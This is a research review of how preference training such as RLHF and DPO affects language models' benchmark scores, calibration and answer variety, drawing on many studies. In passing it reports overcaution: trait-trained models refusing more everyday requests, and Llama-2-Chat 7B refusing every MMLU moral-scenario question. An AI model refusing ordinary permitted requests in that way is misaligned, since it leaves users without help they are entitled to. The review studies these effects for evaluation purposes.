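The ten-point fall on IFEval is hard to attribute to metric mismatch. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer obeys instructions about its form, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas, and a user who gave such an instruction would want the model to follow it.

The loss on GSM8K is more doubtful. The score fell by 114 of 1,319 questions, far too many to be explained by which questions the test happened to include. But a script has to find the final number in each answer, and Kim and colleagues do not report checking whether a new answer style made that harder. Scores fell by only two or three points on the multiple-choice tests, where the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the options. The HumanEval results are noisy, since a fall of 3.7 points is only six of 164 problems.

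The bottom row is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives a higher probability to the answer that people preferred. By this measure, the model trained on the selected 5% learned the preferences slightly better than the one trained on all the pairs, and it lost 0.9 points on the benchmarks instead of 5.4. Part of this improvement comes from training on less data, because training on a random 5% also reduced the loss, to 2.1 points. The two 5% sets were the same size, so the remaining 1.2-point difference must come from which pairs they contained or from chance. Kim and colleagues report one result for each method and no spread between training runs. In Yuan's eight runs, the fall in routing accuracy ranged from 17 to 45 points, so a difference of about one point is weak evidence for any selection rule.

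The loss also depends on the model. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all the pairs, it lost six points on IFEval but only 0.2 on GSM8K. If preference training damaged mathematical ability in general, both models should have shown the damage.

### Lost knowledge, changed defaults and failed execution

An average over five benchmarks cannot show what kind of change took place. To show this, *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) sorts 28 existing benchmarks into three groups. "CAN" covers what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts or solving problems. "WILL" covers what it does by default, including how much it writes and which requests it refuses. "HOW" covers how reliably it follows instructions, such as keeping to a required format or remembering earlier turns of a conversation.

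The researchers used GSM8K in all three groups. They counted correct answers under CAN, checked under WILL whether the model attempted these harmless questions, and checked under HOW whether a program could read its answers when the prompt specified a fixed format. In a single accuracy score, all three kinds of failure would look like worse mathematics.

One study tested seven instruction-tuned models of up to 80 billion parameters after further training on legal or medical data. DPO did much less damage than supervised training on example answers. In a comparison under matched conditions, scores fell on average by about 2% to 3% of their starting value after DPO and by about 13% after supervised training. Factual knowledge largely survived DPO, but performance in languages other than English fell by about 9% in some models, and refusal of unsafe requests fell by 7% in the Llama models. When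 DPO followed supervised training, it often repaired some of the earlier damage. For example, instruction following in the Llama models had fallen by 13.5% and recovered to within 1.7% of its starting level.

Training on Kim and colleagues' full dataset lowered Llama's average score by 7% of its starting value, more than twice the typical DPO loss in Thede and colleagues' *CapTrack*. Kim and colleagues went through their data three times, while Thede and colleagues went through a different set of preference pairs once. The size of the alignment tax measured for DPO in one study is therefore a poor predictor of its size in another.

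Some changes that *CapTrack* counts as forgetting do not make a model worse. Verbosity, one of its measures, fell by up to 7% after DPO, and many users would welcome shorter answers. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application. The groups also overlap in practice, since no prompt is guaranteed to bring out everything a model can do. The 28 benchmarks also do not measure some changes, such as a loss of variety among a model's answers to the same prompt.

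A change in default behavior can look like lost knowledge. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model on examples of short, conversational Korean. The median answer shrank from about 1,480 characters to 152. The share of required investment warnings the model gave, such as that customers could lose their money, fell by about 22 percentage points.

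Han tested whether the model had lost this knowledge by assigning the original and retrained models the same answer lengths. The gap shrank to three to five points at 400 characters or more and disappeared at 200 or fewer, so most of the loss came from giving shorter answers. A later round of training on answers that contained the warnings raised their frequency by 59.7 to 82.1 points, depending on the assigned length, so short answers did not have to omit them. Han used supervised training here, not preferences, and could not fully confirm from the stored records which model had produced which answers. If the result holds, the model kept the knowledge, but customers who never received the warning were still worse off.

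### Comparing models that had equal training

A before-and-after comparison has another weakness, even when the scoring is perfect. Any further training can change a model, whether or not it involves preferences. To separate the two effects, researchers need a control: a copy of the starting model that gets the same amount of training on other data. The change in score then splits into two parts:

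$$S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}} = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{control}}) + (S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{before}})$$

The change in a model's score after preference training combines the effect of ordinary training with the effect of choosing preference training instead. If a model loses five points after preference training and a control given ordinary training loses four, only one point of the loss is specific to preference training, and a before-and-after comparison overstates it. The comparison can also hide a loss. If a preference-trained model gains six points when ordinary training would have added eight, the comparison shows an improvement, although the model scores two points lower than it would have with ordinary training.

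Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used such a control at OpenAI. They trained one model on the company's standard mixture of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a second on the same mixture with 5% replaced by conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Both models had the same starting point and amount of computing power. The second model matched or beat the control on every capability test the researchers reported.

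| Test | Control | With 5% trait data | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | 4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | 4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | 7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | 1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The gains in mathematics and instruction following are not statistically significant, so neither is good evidence of an improvement. Given their intervals, though, a loss of more than 1.1 points in mathematics or 3.5 points in instruction following is unlikely.

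This is the strongest evidence here against a general alignment tax, but the study tests a narrower question than the earlier ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not report the model's scores from before the training, so their result shows only that the trait data did not lower scores compared with more standard data. The other 95% of the mixture may also have maintained the model's skills, which would not happen in a run on preference data alone. And the rewards came from written criteria for each conversation, not from people's choices between answers.

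The error bars in the paper's charts show variation between test samples, and the researchers do not report repeating the training with other random seeds. Adding conversations about honesty and caution surprisingly raised the software engineering score by seven points, but part of that gain could be variation between training runs.

The trait data made the model refuse more often by default. It refused 2.7% of requests in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5% for the control, and 23.9% on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2%. The researchers argue that many of the extra refusals on the alignment tests were appropriate, since those tests often include unsafe requests. They are more concerned about the increase in everyday conversations, which they call meaningful in relative terms. None of the four capability tests would have revealed that increase.

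## GPT-4's exam scores and calibration before and after RLHF

A capability score can stay level while training changes something it does not measure, as the extra refusals in OpenAI's experiment with trait data showed. GPT-4 is the best-known example. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it published results for the base model and the RLHF version. Their exam scores were almost identical, but the RLHF version's probabilities for its answers were much less reliable.

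### Exam scores that held

OpenAI's technical report compares the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions of 28 exams and exam sections, including the US law school admission test, tests for high-school students and three sommelier exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

The prompts contained questions from a similar exam, each with a sample explanation and answer. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for the new question, and OpenAI took the answer letter from it or asked for a letter afterwards. This method suits a before-and-after comparison because the examples show both versions what to write, and a chatty opening doesn't interfere with scoring if the letter comes at the end. OpenAI left essay questions out of the comparison because its way of collecting essays probably favored the model that was better at following instructions.

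Some scores changed much more than the average, in both directions. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. On a 60-question test, each of those changes is eight questions, so chance could explain much of the variation. OpenAI gave no confidence interval for the average change, but the 28 individual changes have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which puts the average roughly between −1.9 and 2.5 points with 90% confidence. That would pass an equivalence test with the five-point margin Yuan used. The interval reflects only variation between exams, since OpenAI compared one base model with one RLHF model.

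### Probabilities that no longer matched the results

In a well-calibrated model, answers with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

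Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is the average confidence across all answers in the bin.

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions. Before preference training, its confidence matches its accuracy in every confidence bin. Afterwards, it picks the same options with more confidence.

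| Questions | Right | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 (60%) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 32 (80%) | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 18 (90%) | 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.10 |

The ECE rises from 0 to 0.4 × 0.13 + 0.4 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.14, while accuracy stays at 74%.

OpenAI measured calibration on part of MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, using the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the RLHF model. These figures average over all four options, so the second understates how overconfident the RLHF model was in its top choice. The four probabilities add up to one and only one option is right, so if the top choice's probability is too high by $g$, the other three are too low by $g$ in total. The average error per option is then $2g/4$,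 or $g/2$, and an ECE of 0.074 would mean that the top choice's probability was about 15 percentage points too high.

A model that gave every MMLU option a probability of 25% would have an ECE of zero, even though those probabilities wouldn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Studies also differ in how they form the bins, so a change in ECE within one study is more informative than a comparison between two.

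The training objectives help explain the change. Suppose an option is right with probability $q$ and the model gives it probability $p$. Pretraining minimizes the average of $-\log p$ over what actually occurs, and the average is lowest when $p = q$. If a reward model instead gives one point for a right choice and none for a wrong one, the expected reward is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The reward is linear in $p$, so it is highest at $p = 1$ whenever $q$ is above one half. A model therefore maximizes its reward by always picking an option that is right 60% of the time. The KL penalty keeps the probability from reaching 1, but it does not make the probability match the accuracy again.

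### What rescaling the temperature recovers

Whether this loss matters depends on how the probabilities are used. Suppose a company accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 and sends the rest to a person. In the example above, it would have sent all 100 answers to a person before the training. Afterwards it would accept 60, of which 10 are wrong, so the model has become worse for that company even though its answers are the same.

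The damage may be easy to repair, however. In a short experiment at Anthropic, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, looked at a model that RLHF had made more helpful and less harmful. Its probabilities were badly calibrated, but dividing their logarithms by a temperature $T$ largely fixed them:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The same value, $T = 2.5$, worked on three tests. In the example above, it would turn 0.73, 0.97 and 0.996 back into 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90.

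The solution to the RLHF objective shows when a single temperature should be enough. If the reward rises in step with the log-probability that an answer already had, so that $r = c \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, then

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

Training has raised every probability to the same power, and a temperature of $1 + c/\beta$ undoes this exactly. But rewards also depend on things like tone and safety, and one temperature cannot undo a shift that differs from question to question. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause this kind of damage. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the shift after RLHF did vary. Its method predicts a separate temperature for each token and improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

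Rescaling leaves the order of the options unchanged, so the model gives the same answers. Someone with access to the token probabilities can recover usable confidence estimates, but only with a set of questions whose answers are known, and perhaps a new set for each kind of task. Rescaling also cannot separate answers that all have a probability of 1.0, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. A correction can assign such a group its average accuracy, but it cannot identify which answers are wrong. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that on MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a raw confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%.

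### What a stated confidence recovers

Most people who use a chat model never see its token probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They gave five chat models 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science ones from SciQ and all of TruthfulQA. A GPT model checked whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

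Since several of the models did not reveal token probabilities, the researchers estimated the probability of an answer from how often it came up in ten samples. They compared this with a confidence that the model stated, either as a number or as a phrase such as "almost certain". A survey of 123 people supplied a probability for each phrase. The table gives GPT-4's calibration errors. (The paper describes the gaps as squared, so they may not be comparable with OpenAI's figures.)

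| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated number, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated number, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Stated phrase | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than confidence estimated from samples on all three datasets. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, helped most on the two harder datasets, perhaps because it made the model consider alternatives. The samples still did worse after the researchers fitted a temperature to both, so differences in the scale of the confidence scores did not explain the whole advantage. On SciQ, the calibration errors after this adjustment were 0.165 for the samples and 0.059 for the four-guess method.

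Tian and colleagues also measured how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, using a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about. GPT-4's stated confidence helped much less on this measure. Averaged over all cutoffs, the four-guess method scored 0.959 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.950 for the samples, and 0.815 on SciQ, compared with 0.820. The only large gain was on TruthfulQA, where the four-guess method scored 0.619 and the samples scored 0.462. For Llama-2-70B-Chat on TriviaQA, stated confidence was better calibrated than the samples but separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

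The result shows that a poorly calibrated chat model can still describe its uncertainty usefully when prompted. In that respect, the loss of calibration resembles an elicitation failure. RLHF may still have affected this ability, because the researchers did not ask base models to state their confidence. Prompting for confidence also does not help a program that reads the token probabilities, which stay the same.

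The wording of ordinary answers is a separate problem from the calibration of a model's probabilities. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score phrases of certainty and doubt. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with a phrase of certainty 0.82, and statements with a phrase of doubt −1.86. Training against such a reward would discourage a model from expressing uncertainty. Raising the temperature, which corrects the probabilities, did not change the tested models' tendency towards confident wording. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias in reward models towards answers that state high confidence, regardless of their quality.

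### When the most probable letter is not the answer

OpenAI based GPT-4's exam scores on answers the model wrote, but based its calibration plots on the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. Many evaluations also use letter probabilities to measure accuracy. They look at the model's probabilities for the first token after the question and count the most probable option letter as its choice. A base model that has just read "Answer:" will usually continue with a letter. A chat model may instead begin with "Sure" or a refusal, and then the ranking of the letters may have little to do with the answer that follows.

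Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option with the highest first-token probability differs from the option in the model's written answer. They gave six instruction-tuned models questions from MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues, shuffling the options ten times for each question. For the survey, they trained a classifier to identify the option in the written answer, and it agreed with human annotation 99% of the time. The table gives the MMLU results for a prompt that asked for only a single letter.

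| Model | Choices that differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-Instruct 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Scoring models by their first token understated the accuracy of every model, by up to 7.4 points. Accuracy changed much less than the choices did, because a mismatch can also replace one wrong option with another or a wrong option with the right one. On the survey questions, which have no right answer, the mismatch was 66.2% for the smallest Llama model and 13.3% for the largest.

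Worked examples, which helped InstructGPT on DROP, could make this problem worse. When a survey prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method gave C as Llama-2-Chat 70B's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was instructed to begin with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

A model can score lower on its written answers than with the first-token method. Llama-2-Chat 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero on that subject, while the first-token method still gave it credit for some of the questions. A user would have seen the refusals, so the study supports scoring what the model writes, whether or not that raises its score. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers are also more robust to changes in a question's wording or layout.

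Wang, Ma and colleagues did not test the models' base versions, so they could not show how much of the mismatch came from preference training. They also tested only option letters, not whole endings like those in HellaSwag. Still, their result raises doubt about GPT-4's calibration plots. If the RLHF model was less likely to start with a bare letter, some of the rise in ECE might reflect letter probabilities that no longer matched its written answer. OpenAI did not report checking for this.

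### Exam questions recast as dialogue

Another way to make the comparison fair is to put the test in the format the model was trained on. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind did this for Sparrow, a chat model that could search the web, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They trained the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on two kinds of human judgment: which of several replies was best, and whether a conversation had broken one of 23 rules. They then recast test questions as dialogue to measure the alignment tax, and found that it was negligible on MMLU.

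The researchers took similar care with BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. They had the model write its answers because comparing the probabilities of the given options would have meant scoring text it would hardly ever produce. They also put five examples in dialogue form in the prompt to show the expected format.

The question format may not be the only reason the drop in performance was small. Glaese and colleagues adjusted only the last 16 of the model's 80 layers and used a KL penalty, which could have limited any loss of knowledge. Scoring the same models in both formats would show how much the dialogue format contributed.

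The MMLU score stayed level after reinforcement learning, but the average bias score on BBQ questions with too little information to answer rose from 0.05 to 0.10. On this scale, 0 means no bias and 1 means that the model always follows the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come from the model saying "I don't know" less often. As with GPT-4, the training had changed how the model dealt with uncertainty, which accuracy on answerable questions does not measure.

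### Calibration since 2023

Recent studies of open models mostly find the same loss of calibration that OpenAI did. GPT-4's plots compare the base model with the finished one, so supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could have caused part of the loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested the training stages separately using three versions of Mistral-7B, and counted differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found poor calibration in models trained with DPO, including versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Temperature scaling improved it, and further fine-tuning designed to restore calibration improved it more.

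Calibration can worsen even when training doesn't use human preferences. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected one was a wrong label or an empty string. This made calibration worse than supervised training did, and so did GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method common in training reasoning models. As the straight-line formula suggests, the likely cause is that these methods favor the best answer without requiring the model's confidence to match its accuracy.

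An older study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), found instead that supervised training on instructions significantly harmed calibration and that RLHF afterwards added little further harm. The training data may explain the different result. Supervised training matches a model's probabilities to example answers, which need not resemble the test questions, and the study found more harm from synthetic examples with an unrepresentative mix of content. If supervised training has already made a model overconfident, RLHF may harm its calibration less.

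Calibration can also change when models reason, writing out a chain of thought before answering. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared models that interpret images with and without reasoning. In most settings, reasoning made the probability of the answer less well calibrated. For one InternVL3 model on a test of visual mathematics, the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. However, confidence measured by agreement between repeated samples became better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. The text of the reasoning may explain the worse calibration of answer probabilities, since a model that has just argued for an answer will assign that answer a high probability even if the argument is wrong. But the effect varies between models, as the Mistral study found that base models became underconfident when they reasoned about mathematics.

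The evidence is thinner for leading commercial models. The study that found so many probabilities of 1.0 also showed that a fitted correction reduced GPT-4o's ECE to 0.048 or less on every benchmark it used. This suggests that the probabilities still carried useful information in early 2025, but the study had no base model for comparison. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training still degrades calibration because developers optimize accuracy and seldom measure anything else, and because most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. It still cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 for the claim that RLHF hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. The 2023 pattern therefore holds for several small open models, but it is unknown how far it applies to the largest models of late 2026.

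## Less varied answers after RLHF

A loss of variety is easier to miss than poor calibration because nothing is wrong with any single answer. Human evaluators usually compare one answer from each model. Suppose a preference-trained model writes the same good poem every time someone asks for a poem about autumn, while an SFT model writes a different and slightly worse one each time. The preference-trained model wins every comparison, but a teacher who needs 20 different poems for a class would be better off with the SFT model.

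A preference-trained model that keeps writing the same poem can win most comparisons with an SFT model, even when the SFT model's best poems are better. Suppose the repeated poem deserves 7 out of 10, while 70% of the SFT model's poems deserve a 6 and 30% deserve a 9. The preference-trained model wins 70% of the comparisons. But someone who asks each model for five poems and keeps the best gets a 7 from the preference-trained model and has an 83% chance of getting a 9 from the SFT model.

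### How preference training narrows the answers

Preference training can reduce variety among equally good answers if people reward some of them more than others. In theory, answers that receive the same reward keep the same probabilities relative to each other. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the loss of variety to typicality bias, annotators' tendency to prefer familiar text.

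As with calibration, a bias in the preferences can raise the model's pre-RLHF probabilities to a power. If three equally good metaphors have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising these to the fifth power and rescaling them gives 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. More preference data would not remove the bias, because it is in the preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it.

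### Variety and generalization in one experiment

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of the same models. They used data collected by Stiennon and colleagues to train LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, and repeated the experiment with five sizes of an older model, OPT. For general instructions, they used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project.

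To measure variety, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. If $D$ is a measure of how much a set of texts differs, $O_i$ is the set of summaries for post $i$, and $o_i$ is one summary from that set, then

$$D_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D(O_i) \qquad D_{\text{across}} = D(\{o_1, \ldots, o_{500}\})$$

A low $D_{\text{within}}$ means the model repeats itself when it gets the same post again. A low $D_{\text{across}}$ means it writes similar things about different posts.

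The researchers used three versions of $D$. The first counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts the average similarity between embeddings from 1. The third uses a language model to check whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, and gives a higher score when more of them contradict. The table gives the results for the largest OPT model, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

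| Measure | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

After RLHF, one model's summaries of a single post were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.94. That model lost no variety across posts, but the smallest OPT model did, and its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.73 to 0.63. LLaMA also lost much of its variety in wording and meaning within a post and a little across posts, but its score for variety in logic barely changed.

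Kirk and colleagues found that this loss of variety came with better generalization, the ability to handle inputs unlike the training data. They tested the summarization models on news articles and the instruction models on new kinds of instructions, and asked GPT-4 to compare the outputs with references. RLHF beat SFT on every test. On instructions with several steps, the hardest of these tests, its performance also dropped less than SFT's. On news articles, performance dropped by about the same amount for both methods.

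RLHF improved generalization and reduced variety mostly on different tasks, although the researchers describe the result as a tradeoff between the two. Its clearest advantage in generalization was on instructions, where an initial test found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. Variety fell in summaries, where the researchers consider it less important. The evidence from news articles also depends on the judge. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summaries to the references 24% of the time and the SFT summaries 8% of the time, while people preferred each kind to the references 30% of the time.

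When the researchers raised the KL penalty from 0.05 to as much as 1.0, summaries of the same post became less varied and generally worse. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, a stronger penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's variety, so the training had probably not come close to that solution.

Training stages other than RLHF can remove the most variety from a model's answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models, called Think and Instruct, through supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its variety in supervised training, while Instruct lost most of its variety in DPO. Reinforcement learning restored about 5% of the variety Think had lost.

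### Ten samples with one meaning

Some methods estimate a model's uncertainty from the variety of its answers, such as the ten-sample method that Tian and colleagues compared with stated confidence. They sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Ten answers with ten meanings give an entropy of 2.30, and ten answers with one meaning give 0. If a model repeats one wrong answer ten times, it therefore looks as certain as if it had repeated a right one.

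In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens. The title refers to the loss of this uncertainty signal, not to lower benchmark scores. Qwen3-14B, a preference-trained model, answered each of TruthfulQA's 790 questions ten times. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, so the entropy was zero. Its AUROC on those questions, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one, was therefore 0.5, the same as guessing. The average entropy of the model's token probabilities did somewhat better on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.603.

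To find the cause, Liu compared models before and after training on 200 of the questions.

| Model | Training | Questions with one group | Average groups in ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| | Instruct | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
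| | SFT, DPO and RL | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The difference between the Qwen models is large, but it reflects all of the training after the base model. Liu concludes from the Mistral models that DPO causes the collapse. However, 4.0% is only eight questions, and supervised training reduced the average number of groups about as much as DPO did. In the Llama models, that average rose slightly after the preference stage. The safer conclusion is that the loss of variety differs widely between training recipes.

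The grouping rule also compares only the pairs of letters that two answers share, so it can put two wordings of one fact in different groups, and it makes short answers look more alike. The main test cut answers off at 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 32% to 8%. Other rules give very different results. On the 200 Qwen questions, models that check whether answers imply each other put all the answers in one group for only 6% to 9% of questions, while a rule based on embeddings did so for 79% of the full set. The base model's answers almost never fell into a single group under the main rule, so some loss of variety is well supported, but the 40% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often the answers mean the same thing.

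### The same ideas from different models

Different models often give similar answers to the same open-ended request, so using several may add little variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, and reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models gave the same motto word for word.

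These similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers with different ideas would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed answers from 43 of the models. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Using a sampling method meant to increase variety, Jiang and colleagues had found that 61.2% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8. That share is about two to three times as high, so pairs with different ideas don't account for all of the similarity, but much of it comes from answering the same request in a similar style.

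The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models and 90.2% of the answers from the original 43. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. A river is a very old metaphor for time, and people might choose it often too. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but did not use the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

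Neither study compared models before and after preference training, so neither can show that this training caused the sameness. Shared training text is another possible cause.

### When variety matters

If a model is asked ten times what happens when you eat watermelon seeds, it should answer each time that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body. Low variety on such a question is a problem only for someone who uses disagreement between samples to detect errors.

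Less varied answers are a bigger problem in creative work. Of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected, 58% were for creative content and 15% were for brainstorming. People who each receive one good idea may not notice that everyone else received it too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment in which AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

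Variety also helps when a program can check many attempts and keep one that works. Suppose one model solves the same 40% of problems every time and never solves the rest, while another has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each independent attempt. The first model does better with one attempt, but with ten attempts it still solves 40%, while the second solves 97%.

When a model simulates a population, its answers can vary too much or too little. If 60% of people would answer yes to a survey question, a model that always answers yes makes the best guess about any one person but badly misrepresents the group. A model that answers yes half the time is also wrong, because its answers vary too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the direction of the error depends on the model and the dataset, and that supervised fine-tuning can reduce both kinds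 of error.

### Whether prompts or sampling restore it

If a different prompt brings the variety back, the loss is an elicitation failure. Changing only how the model samples its tokens does little. In a small test by Liu, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 62% to 38%. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method called min-p, which reduced only the most extreme repetition. Their result is weak evidence against sampling changes in general, since Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the human ratings from min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity.

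Changing the prompt works better, though the gain depends on the measure. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. The variety of the models' pooled answers almost tripled by one measure based on embeddings, and the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The researchers did not test whether the answers were as good.

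Asking for many answers at once gives the clearest evidence of an elicitation failure. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model for several answers, each with a probability, they recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, by Liu's account. The probabilities may not be necessary, since asking for all the answers worked about as well in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026). On simple questions with many valid answers, one answer from GPT-4o covered 6% of the possibilities, ten covered 48% and 100 covered 93%.

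Since the model can still list those answers, much of the loss is in what it gives by default, although the third that Zhang and colleagues did not recover could be truly lost. The default still matters to people who ask once and to developers who sample the same prompt many times. The chat format may be part of the cause. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the special markers around chat messages considerably narrow the output. Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, a method that keeps rare but good answers in the preference data.

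### Comparing sets of answers

Evaluators can detect the loss of variety by comparing several answers from each model. In one design, evaluators see five answers from each model to the same request and choose the more useful set. This suits brainstorming, where the value of an idea depends on what else is on the list. Evaluators should also mark which answers express the same idea, because comparing letter pairs or embeddings doesn't reliably show this.

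Another design scores the best of $k$ attempts:

$$V_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(q_1, \ldots, q_k)\right]$$

where $q_1$ to $q_k$ are the quality ratings of the separate answers. In the poem example, the repetitive model scores 7 for every $k$. The SFT model scores 6.9 with one attempt and 8.5 with five, so the ranking reverses.

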